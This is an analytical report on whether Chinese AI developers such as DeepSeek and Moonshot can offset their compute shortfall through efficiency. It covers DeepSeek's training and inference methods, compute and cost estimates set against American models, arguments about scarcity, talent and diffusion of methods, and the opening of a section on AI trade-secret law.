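One way to speed up such a chip is to use shorter numbers. Large training runs in 2024 typically used 16 bits for each number. Using 8 bits in theory doubles the speed of the main calculations, but an 8-bit number can take only 256 values. Developers scale these values to fit the largest number in a block, so one unusually large number can leave many others rounded to almost zero. DeepSeek limited this error by scaling small groups separately, using groups of 128 numbers for the signals passing through the network and blocks of 128 by 128 for the weights.

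A second problem was that the H800 adds up the products of 8-bit numbers with only about 14 bits of precision. In one of DeepSeek's tests, this caused errors of nearly 2 percent. The company therefore moved the running totals to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. It also kept 16 or 32 bits for the most sensitive parts of the network. To check the method, DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each, and their loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss from 16-bit training.

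The slow links between chips were the other bottleneck. In V3's training, sending tokens to their experts and back took about as long as the calculations, so chips that did one after the other would spend half their time waiting. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, splits the work into pieces and pairs them so that the data for one piece travels while the chip calculates another. Almost all of the communication then happens during the calculations, which could nearly double the speed. This requires setting aside 20 of each chip's 132 processor units to manage the traffic. To limit traffic between servers, which have eight chips each, DeepSeek also sends each token to at most four of them.

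The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* doesn't give a combined speed-up for these methods, but comparing V3 with V2, which DeepSeek also trained on H800s, gives a rough estimate. V3 has 76 percent more active parameters but took only 4 percent more GPU-hours per trillion tokens, so each chip did about 1.7 times as much useful work per hour.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) carries both ideas further. The models store their expert weights in 4 bits, which saves memory but doesn't make them run faster on existing chips. A new program also divides the experts into groups and starts calculating on each group as soon as its data arrives. It ran typical inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong programs without this overlap, and up to 1.96 times as fast for jobs such as generating answers during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek tested it on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

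Part of the benefit only makes up for the handicap that export controls created. A developer with unrestricted H100s spends less time waiting for data, so it gains less from hiding the delay.

### Reinforcement learning without a second model

In reinforcement learning, training has to establish whether an answer was better or worse than expected. The standard method trains a second model, the critic, to predict the score. The critic is usually about as large as the model in training and takes a lot of memory and calculation. In February 2024 DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without it. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's advantage is

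advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model gives four answers to a maths problem and two are right. With scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, and training makes the right ones more likely.

DeepSeek has not said how much compute GRPO saves overall. GRPO removes one of the two models that the standard method trains, but it needs several answers to every question, and generating answers often takes more compute than training on them. GRPO has probably cut total compute by less than half.

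GRPO had little effect on the total cost of DeepSeek's early models because post-training was a small part of it. V3's entire post-training took 5,000 of its 2.8 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek later put the cost of the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into the reasoning model R1 at $294,000, about 5 percent of what it reported for V3. GRPO matters more now that developers spend more on post-training. For V4, DeepSeek used GRPO to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all.

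### DeepSeek-V3's training compute

Analysts estimate training compute with a simple rule. For each token, the model performs about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. For V3,

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

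The reported chip time can be checked against the FLOP. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Dividing the FLOP by that time gives about 343 trillion operations per second for each chip. An H800's peak is about 1,979 trillion at 8 bits and half that at 16 bits, so V3's training ran at 17 percent of the 8-bit peak, or 35 percent of the 16-bit peak. Both are plausible for a large run, whereas a far higher figure would suggest that DeepSeek had left out some of the chip time. At 3.7 days per trillion tokens, the cluster would have needed 54 days, which fits DeepSeek's statement that pre-training took less than two months.

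The best American comparison is Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta published the details of its training. It came out in July 2024, five months before V3. It is a dense model, so all 405 billion parameters are active, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
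| Training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chip time | 2.8 million H800 hours | 30.8 million H100 hours |
| Operations per second per chip | about 340 trillion | about 340 trillion |

V3 took 11 to 12 times less compute to train than Meta's model, and it outperformed every other open-weight model in DeepSeek's tests. The two companies' chips ran at almost the same speed, so V3's advantage came almost entirely from needing fewer calculations. Mixture-of-experts accounts for most of that reduction, since the two models trained on similar amounts of text. DeepSeek's 8-bit training and DualPipe only brought its chips up to the speed of Meta's H100s, which ran mostly at 16 bits but had faster links.

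### What the $5.6 million counts

The best-known number about Chinese AI, DeepSeek's estimate that training V3 cost $5.576 million, uses the same GPU-hours. DeepSeek multiplied the 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training accounts for $5.328 million of the total, training the model to handle longer texts for $238,000, and post-training for $10,000.

The figure is thus an estimated rental bill for one successful run. DeepSeek said in the same passage that it left out earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. Since experiments use more compute than final training runs, they are probably the largest computing cost left out. Renting the same cluster for a year at $2 per GPU-hour would cost $36 million, and DeepSeek had more chips than that. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek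 had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. If the reports were right, all of DeepSeek's chips together could have supplied V3's GPU-hours in about 56 hours.

DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 also omits salaries and much of the cost of data. For example, DeepSeek used one of its R1 models to teach V3 to reason, but the figure does not include the cost of training that R1 model. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of training on American models' outputs, and said this had let DeepSeek understate its costs, according to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless". If they are true, the GPU-hours may still be correct, but the cost figure would omit what American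 companies spent to build the models that DeepSeek learned from.

At the $2 per GPU-hour used to calculate V3's $5.6 million training cost, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $62 million to train, or 11 times as much. Many commentators instead compared the $5.6 million with the entire budgets of American companies, which made DeepSeek look hundreds of times more efficient.

### Whether DeepSeek beat the trend

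A saving of that size might still have been normal for the time, because the compute needed for a given capability was falling for everyone. Amodei argued this in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model at the time, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic had trained it nine to twelve months before the essay, and DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December 2024. If costs fall about fourfold a year, a model as good as Sonnet should have cost a third or a quarter as much by January 2025. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, by a gap equivalent to about a factor of two in compute. A model of V3's quality could therefore have cost an eighth as much as Sonnet and still have been on trend. V3's actual saving was about that or less, so he concluded that DeepSeek was on trend at best. He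 credited the company with real innovations in mixture-of-experts and in the memory that models use while generating text. In his view, the surprise was that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected fall in costs.

Amodei knew Anthropic's costs, but he did not publish an exact figure, and his essay argued for strict export controls. The factor of two was his own judgement. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 performed about as well as Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o on standard benchmarks, though it was behind both on factual questions in English. Without the factor of two, the trend predicts only a three- or fourfold saving, and V3's saving would probably have been larger.

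The strongest evidence that DeepSeek was ahead is the comparison with Llama 3.1 405B, because both DeepSeek and Meta published their compute. The reasoning models released soon afterwards allow another comparison. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1 and gives a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's o1. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the added training used little compute, so it is in effect a guess at the training compute of GPT-4o, which came out seven months before V3.

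The table divides each saving by the saving that the general trend would have produced in the time between the models. It uses two estimates of the trend, Amodei's fourfold a year and Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year. A result above 1 means DeepSeek beat the trend.

| American model | Saving by DeepSeek | Months between models | Left over at 4-fold a year | Left over at 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
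| Llama 3.1 405B, compared with V3 | 11.5-fold | 5 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| o1 (guess), compared with R1 | 10-fold | 7 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with V3 | 5.4-fold | 8 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

The last row compares costs instead of FLOP, using $30 million for "a few tens of millions". Its eight months is the approximate time between the two training runs, based on Amodei's dates, while the other rows use the time between releases. All three rows are calculated as if the models were equally good. If Amodei was right about V3's quality, the results in the last row fall by half, to 1.1 and 0.6.

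DeepSeek clearly did better than Meta, but Meta had chosen a simple dense design because it was easier to train reliably. Llama 3.1 405B was not among the most efficient American models, so its row overstates DeepSeek's lead over the leading developers. The other two rows depend on a guess and an undisclosed cost. At the end of 2024, DeepSeek was plausibly anywhere from equally efficient to two or three times as efficient as the best American developers. In the worked example of a tenfold compute gap, being two or three times as efficient would still leave a three- to fivefold gap in effective compute.

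Later models give little reason to think that Chinese methods have improved unusually fast. Kimi K3 came out about a year after K2, so its 2.5-fold gain is close to the 2.7-fold yearly rate that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found for pre-training in general. The rule for training compute gives similar results for DeepSeek's newer models:

| Model | Release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training compute |
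|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 21 billion | 8.1 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

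Before post-training, V4-Flash beats V3.2, an updated V3, on most of DeepSeek's internal benchmarks. It took about a quarter less compute than V3 had sixteen months earlier. That saving is a lower limit on the efficiency gain, because V4-Flash did more than match the older model. DeepSeek improved its strongest model, V4-Pro, partly by using more compute, about three times as much as V3 took.

### Savings in serving users

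DeepSeek's savings are larger and easier to see once a model is in use. When a model writes, the attention step compares each new token with all the earlier ones. To avoid reprocessing the whole text every time, the chip stores two lists of numbers, the keys and the values, for every earlier token in every layer. This KV cache grows with the length of the text and often limits how many users a chip can serve at once.

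DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, introduced with V2, stores a short summary from which the model can rebuild the keys and values. Each layer of V3 stores 576 numbers per token, 57 times fewer than the 32,768 that a standard design of the same dimensions would store. Other developers had already found less drastic ways to shrink the key-value cache, and DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model used one of them. V2's cache was 93.3 percent smaller than that model's, and V2 could generate up to 5.76 times as much text in the same time.

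A smaller cache does not by itself reduce the number of comparisons. In ordinary attention, a text that is twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons. The sparse attention that DeepSeek introduced in September 2025 first scores the earlier tokens in a quick, low-precision step, then compares the new token in full only with the highest-scoring ones. V4 combines this with compression. Some layers merge each short run of tokens into one entry and then select the most relevant entries, while others merge much longer runs and attend to all the resulting entries. The most recent tokens stay uncompressed, since nearby words usually matter most.

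With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of V3.2's calculations per token and 10 percent of its cache, although it has more active parameters. V4-Flash needs 10 percent of V3.2's calculations and 7 percent of its cache. These are best cases, because the savings shrink with shorter texts, where attention is a smaller part of the computation.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes DeepSeek's newest design, which uses 8 billion active parameters to read a token and 16 billion to write one. The model has two halves of 20 layers each. The second half takes the keys and values for the whole text from the output of the first, so most of the user's text never has to pass through the second half in full. The model also shares its cache of keys and values between layers and stores it in 4 bits. DeepSeek (2026) says that the cache takes a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory as the previous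 generation's and is 437 times smaller than that of its first model. Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory for its chips, so a smaller cache eases one of China's tightest shortages.

Cheaper inference helps with training as well, because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate enormous numbers of answers.

Prices show how far serving costs have fallen. V4.1-Flash costs $0.15 per million tokens of new input and $0.60 per million tokens of output at off-peak hours, and twice as much at peak hours, according to Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*. Input already in the cache costs only $0.003 per million tokens off-peak. This discount matters most for agents, which reread the same files and instructions at every step. A job in which an agent reads ten million tokens, nine million of them from the cache, and writes 100,000 would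 cost about $0.24 at off-peak prices, compared with $1.56 without the discount.

Not all Chinese models are this cheap. Moonshot charges $0.30 for cached input, $3 for new input and $15 for output with K3, according to its announcement of the model, Kimi (2026). The same job would cost $7.20 with K3, thirty times as much as with V4.1-Flash. Anthropic charged the same rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

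Prices are also an imperfect guide to costs. DeepSeek may accept thin margins to win customers, and American companies may charge far more than their models cost to serve. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that DeepSeek had cut its price for cached input by 60 percent. A cut that large is plausible given how much the cache shrank, but competition could explain part of it. American developers rarely publish their designs, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the same savings those developers have made.

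A low price per token is of little use if a model needs many more tokens to finish a job. DeepSeek promised "shorter outputs" and faster completion of tasks with V4.1-Flash-1017, the October update covered in Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026). The cheaper V4.1-Flash had the top scores in several software and automation tests that DeepSeek published, but 刘 notes that it was still behind the best closed American models on graduate-level science questions.

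Evidence on the cost of whole tasks is thin. Ameya Kanitkar, a co-founder of Larridin, which tracks how companies use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75 percent of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American ones. He was referring to Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and two versions of Kimi K2. The estimate covers only the work that Larridin tracks, and "reasonably well" is a loose standard. A company that tried the Chinese model first and gave the quarter of tasks it failed to an American model would pay 45 percent (0.2 + 0.25) of the cost of using the American model for everything. The true figure would probably be higher, because spotting the failures would also cost money and the remaining tasks would be the hardest.

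## Whether efficiency gains help the side with less compute more

The argument that efficiency can close the compute gap has three premises:

1. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability.
2. Chinese developers invent such methods or obtain them from others.
3. American developers gain less from those methods than Chinese developers do.

There is good evidence that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold a year, and that DeepSeek and Moonshot have contributed some of the methods responsible. But if both sides gain equally, a tenfold gap stays tenfold, so the argument that efficiency offsets less compute depends on whether Chinese developers gain more.

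### Scarcity and the cost of taking risks

The most common reason to expect unequal gains is that scarcity forces developers to be efficient. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed the Chinese industry's focus on efficiency partly to its limited access to compute and capital. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that chip scarcity probably encouraged many of the innovations that Chinese developers then published. In *The Open Weight Advantage*, Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy goes further, suggesting that export controls may be limiting China's compute while "backfiring on the metric that actually matters, frontier performance".

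Scarce compute influenced some of this work. DeepSeek would have had less reason to work around communication delays if its chips had had faster links. But American companies also have strong reasons to save compute. Anthropic's compute bill is close to $40 billion a year, so a method that cut it by 10 percent would save about $4 billion a year, roughly ten times what Zhipu spent on compute in 2025.

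A better argument is that small developers can take more risks. Epoch AI notes that a failed training run costs a large developer far more, so it may stick to proven recipes. At $2 per GPU-hour, a failed run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would waste less than $6 million, while one the size of Llama 3.1 405B's would waste $62 million. Meta's choice of a simple dense design for reliability fits this pattern. But a developer with ten times the compute can try more risky ideas in small runs, so it has reason to be more cautious only about ideas that need a very large run to test.

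### Research talent

China also has many researchers. It has four times America's population and produces twice as many PhDs in science and engineering, according to *Why America Wins*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. Hampton (2025), in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, writes that China publishes the most machine-learning papers, though American ones are cited more.

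American companies can pay more, however. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living, the American pay is about twice as high. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there, and the United States also recruits from the rest of the world.

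The AI Futures Project argues that even a two- to fourfold advantage in talent would matter little, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. It modelled a company whose research workforce grows a thousandfold, with every new worker as good as the best human researchers, while its compute stays the same. Progress became only 25 times faster. If speed rises as a fixed power of the number of researchers, that implies

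speed ∝ researchers^0.47

With this formula, two to four times as many researchers would make progress 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast. An advantage of that size would matter more than the essay's phrase "barely even registers" suggests. But the formula probably overstates the effect of headcount alone, because the modelled workforce also improved in quality. The figure of 25 also comes from a forecast, not a measurement.

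### Methods that work at any scale

Some improvements work even in small training runs. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues tested several of them on two small versions of GPT-2. They trained an unmodified model for 50,000 steps, then counted how many steps a modified model took to reach the same loss. If it took 25,000 steps, the modification has a gain of 2. If the modified model never reached that loss, they compared how many steps each model took to reach the modified model's best loss.

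| Technique | Gain with about 50 million weights | Gain with about 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps the network's internal numbers in a workable range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (a faster program for attention) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (shrinks the KV cache) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
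| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention saves almost no FLOP, but it cut training time by 22 percent in the smaller model and 34 percent in the larger one.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware limits cannot stop progress altogether. That is reasonable, but the gap may still not close. A technique that saves the same proportion of compute at every scale helps both sides equally. A technique favours the side with less compute only if the proportion it saves shrinks as runs get larger.

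The drop from 3.48 to 1.80 fits this pattern but is weak evidence for it. Two tiny models cannot establish a trend, and the runs were about a twelfth as long as a full training run of the larger model, so they may favour techniques that mainly speed up early training. Some results are also inconsistent. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the unmodified version, so its gain should have been at least 1, but it was lower.

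The largest gains seem to favour big developers. Sanderson and colleagues estimate from earlier papers that the Transformer brought a 20- to 50-fold gain and mixture-of-experts a 7- to 11-fold gain, and they class both as working best at scale. Gundlach and colleagues likewise conclude that developers with large budgets benefit more from new algorithms. Their measured exponents imply that ten times the compute lowers the avoidable part of the loss by 14 percent with an LSTM and by 19 percent with a Transformer. The switch to Transformers therefore made having more compute a bigger advantage, and another innovation of that kind would again favour the side with more compute.

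### Compute as a limit on research

New algorithmic ideas often take little compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and totals the compute that each one's inventors used in their published experiments. About half could have been developed on eight H100s or fewer. A quarter needed almost no compute, because they produce the same result with a more efficient program. Even the experiments in the original Transformer paper took only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. Barnett infers that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states.

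However, his figures leave out much of the compute used in research, including failed experiments, most of the later work needed to show that an idea still works in large models, post-training, and whatever closed developers such as OpenAI have not published. The compute used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed a negligible amount. If that continues, the median one in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP, nearly a third of V3's pre-training compute. A company like DeepSeek could use that much compute on each of a few promising ideas, but not on each of hundreds of unpromising ones.

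Finding out which methods work at scale may therefore take much more compute than inventing them. Hampton describes a Chinese laboratory that was developing techniques similar to those behind Sora, OpenAI's video generator, at about the time Sora came out. The laboratory lacked the compute to apply them to videos longer than a few seconds.

Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed many of the most important innovations, including modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. It acknowledges that they may not have needed their large budgets, and Barnett's figure for the Transformer suggests that in at least one case they did not. Barnett also thinks scarce compute could lead researchers to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and perhaps find methods better suited to small systems. Such methods might give Chinese developers an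 advantage, but nobody has yet shown this happening on a large scale.

### Methods flow in both directions

Chinese developers can't easily keep an advantage that they publish. Moonshot and DeepSeek release model weights and detailed reports, which American companies use. For example, Moonshot took the Muon optimiser from American researchers and made it work in very large models. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, then used Muon to train Inkling, its first open-weight model, according to Raschka's *Inkling architecture benchmark notes*.

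The American company Thinking Machines combined a Chinese design with a much larger training run to build its model Inkling. Inkling's mixture-of-experts design largely follows DeepSeek-V3's, according to 吴 (2026), in *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, an article from China's state news agency Xinhua. Thinking Machines pre-trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, about three times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. It then trained the model on data generated by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

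Other American companies start from the Chinese weights themselves. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer 2 model by training Kimi K2.5 further on code and then applying reinforcement learning. Cursor confirmed the model's origin only after users found references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model went into Kimi and the rest into its own training. By that estimate, using Kimi saved Cursor about a quarter of the compute, equivalent to a 1.33-fold efficiency gain. The estimate excludes the experiments Cursor would have needed to design its own base model, which it also avoided.

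Chen (2026) reports in *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* that the legal AI company Harvey built its Tenet model on Kimi K3. Harvey trained Tenet for about two months in some 1,750 simulated legal work settings. According to 吴, Tenet fully completes nearly twice as many general legal tasks as the original K3. Both articles come from Chinese state media, which have an interest in showing that Chinese AI is influential, but the evidence on Cursor comes from the company's own report.

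American businesses also use Chinese models. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But OpenRouter is not representative, because most Claude users, for example, get it elsewhere. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reported that, in spending data from the payments company Ramp, the share of AI-buying businesses that paid for platforms serving open models rose from 4.5 percent in January to 6.1 percent in July.

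OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose how much they borrow from Chinese research, but they can read the reports that Chinese developers publish and test the weights they release. American methods are harder to obtain. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) notes that OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost no such details about GPT-4 in 2023. Unpublished methods spread through leaks, staff who change jobs and independent rediscovery.

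This difference in openness puts Chinese developers at a disadvantage. A published Chinese technique gives its inventor an advantage only until rivals finish their next training runs, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months. The advantage from a secret American technique may last longer. But rivals can sometimes reconstruct a method quickly from very little information. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. In biology, a small academic team came fairly close to the performance of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, before DeepMind had published the details.

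### Comparing developers directly

If scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient, they should get better results than American developers from the same compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) offers a way to check this. The researchers collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of each score came from training compute, the general progress of the field, the developer's own methods and the particular model.

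The table converts the estimates for developers into efficiency relative to DeepSeek. A value of 2 means a developer needs half as much compute as DeepSeek to reach the same score. The last column covers the 61 major-developer models with the most training compute.

| Developer | Country | All models | Larger models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | 3.1 | 0.2 |
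| 01.AI | China | 10 | 0.6 |
| Meta | United States | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Google | United States | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic | United States | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| OpenAI | United States | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| xAI | United States | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| Microsoft | United States | 27 | 1.3 |

Chinese developers show no sign of a general advantage in efficiency. Among larger models, DeepSeek was about seven times as efficient as Meta, but only about level with Google and apparently behind OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap with Meta is close to what DeepSeek's compute saving over Llama 3.1 405B suggested after allowing for the trend in efficiency.

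These rankings are rough. The group had to rely on one website's guesses for the compute of many closed models, and the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic have wide margins of error. xAI's high score is suspicious, since Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. The method also makes a developer look efficient if it trained on another model's outputs, and it excludes reasoning models such as R1. The results are therefore better evidence against a large Chinese advantage than for a particular American one.

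Mertens and colleagues also found that compute accounted for 77 percent of the top model's performance at the start of the period and 88 percent at the end. The top model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over that time, while general progress in methods had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

Epoch AI took a different approach and reached a similar conclusion in April 2026, that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot fully make up for the shortfall. It expects inventing methods to favour the side with more compute, if either, and copying methods to help both. It thinks only training on a stronger model's outputs clearly favours the developer that is behind, perhaps by several-fold. It stresses that its evidence is limited and that a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change these conclusions.

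The AI Futures Project is just as sceptical about efficiency, yet it forecast that China would trail by only three to six months through 2028. This is mainly because it assumed that China would combine 10 percent of the world's AI compute in one national project, while the leading American company would have 15 to 20 percent. That would shrink the compute gap between the top developers to twofold or less, even if China had no advantage in methods.

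### Wider access and a moving frontier

Better methods can help a follower a great deal even if the follower never catches up. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of AI capabilities becoming cheaper. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year, so the developers with the largest budgets keep reaching new levels first.

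Their model has two steps. Money buys compute at a rate that depends on hardware, and compute buys performance at a rate that depends on algorithms:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Both functions rise over time, so the same investment buys more performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The largest investor is the first to reach the level of performance at which a capability appears. A medium-sized company reaches it later, and eventually an individual can afford it, but by then the largest investor is well beyond it. Export controls act on the hardware step, and the AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that they make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. The controls do not directly affect the algorithmic step, f_a, so China still benefits from better algorithms.

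Mertens and colleagues' data clearly show the access effect. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over the study period. Shared progress and developers' own methods contributed about equally to that fall.

The leader's advantage is worth less if extra performance stops being useful. Once classifiers could read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy, there was little left to gain, and followers caught up. A brief from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE, 2026) predicts something similar for AI in general. It argues that each extra dollar of compute improves models less, so "meek" models with modest budgets will approach the best ones. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that proprietary methods could slow this process but would not prevent it in the long run if some progress is shared.

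On the Transformer's loss curve, which has an exponent of 0.093, the difference in loss between two developers with a tenfold gap in compute halves when both increase their effective compute about 1,700-fold. But a smaller difference in loss does not necessarily mean a smaller difference in what the models can do. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built from benchmarks, a tenfold gap in compute corresponds to the same difference in points regardless of how much compute the two developers have. In cyber conflict or financial trading, where one side gains by beating the other, even a small advantage could be decisive.

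The two effects matter for different policy aims. Hampton distinguishes between keeping China behind the United States and keeping it from acquiring certain capabilities at all. If the aim is to stay ahead, the performance effect helps, and controls can keep working for as long as they maintain a large compute gap. If the aim is to deny China a specific capability, such as designing biological weapons, controls can only delay its acquisition because of the access effect. If the compute required fell tenfold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in two years, less than a third of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3.

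Limits on training compute have the same weakness. *The Closing Window* warns that governments would have to keep lowering these limits, which would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments should use the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its spread to prepare defences. The leader's better models are also most useful for defence during that time, although attack may remain easier in some fields, such as biology.

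### When AI systems do the research

AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies, which could make compute even more important. A company with more chips can run more of these systems, and its systems may also be better. Pilz and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged the gains so far to be "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that to change within a few years. It warned that the capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap stayed the same.

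Under the formula implied by the AI Futures Project's model, a tenfold larger research workforce speeds up progress about threefold. A leader with ten times as many chips for running AI researchers could therefore invent methods about three times as fast, not counting the effect of its larger budget for experiments.

Faster progress also makes copying less effective. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a developer whose methods are six months out of date needs about three times as much compute as the leader. If progress were three times as fast, with a tenfold fall every four months, the same developer would need about 30 times as much. It would have to copy three times as fast to keep its disadvantage from growing.

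Imitation might speed up somewhat, since AI systems that do research can also help a follower reconstruct a rival's methods. Chinese developers have strong models they can use for this, and DeepSeek's models need little compute to run, so it can run more copies on each chip. Leading American companies need part of their compute to serve customers. These factors could reduce the leader's advantage, but American companies can also run DeepSeek's open-weight models or adopt the techniques that make them efficient.

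## What counts as industrial espionage in AI, and the documented cases

Leading American developers publish little about how they build their models. Chinese developers can try to work out the missing details, hire people who know them, or steal them. Industrial espionage means obtaining a company's secrets without authorisation, through insiders, intrusion or deception. In the best-known AI case with a link to China, a jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 of stealing files about Google's AI supercomputers. There is no public evidence that those files improved a Chinese model.

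### The American legal test

American law has no offence called industrial espionage. Prosecutors use the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which created two crimes, theft of trade secrets and economic espionage. Both require a trade secret. Under the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), almost any business or technical information can be one, even if nobody has written it down. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, sets three conditions:

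1. Others who could profit from the information do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.
2. The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
3. The information has economic value because it is secret.

A developer's unpublished training methods will often meet all three conditions. Even a training recipe made up entirely of published techniques can qualify, because a novel combination of public information can itself be a secret. This matters in AI because rivals know most of the ingredients of a good training run, but not which ones a leading developer chose or in what proportions. But a developer that let every contractor download its training code might not meet the second condition.

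In a trade secret lawsuit, the owner has to prove that the information was secret. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned a $40 million verdict for Comet Technologies USA against XP Power because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that XP Power had to prove the claimed secrets were lawfully discoverable, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*.

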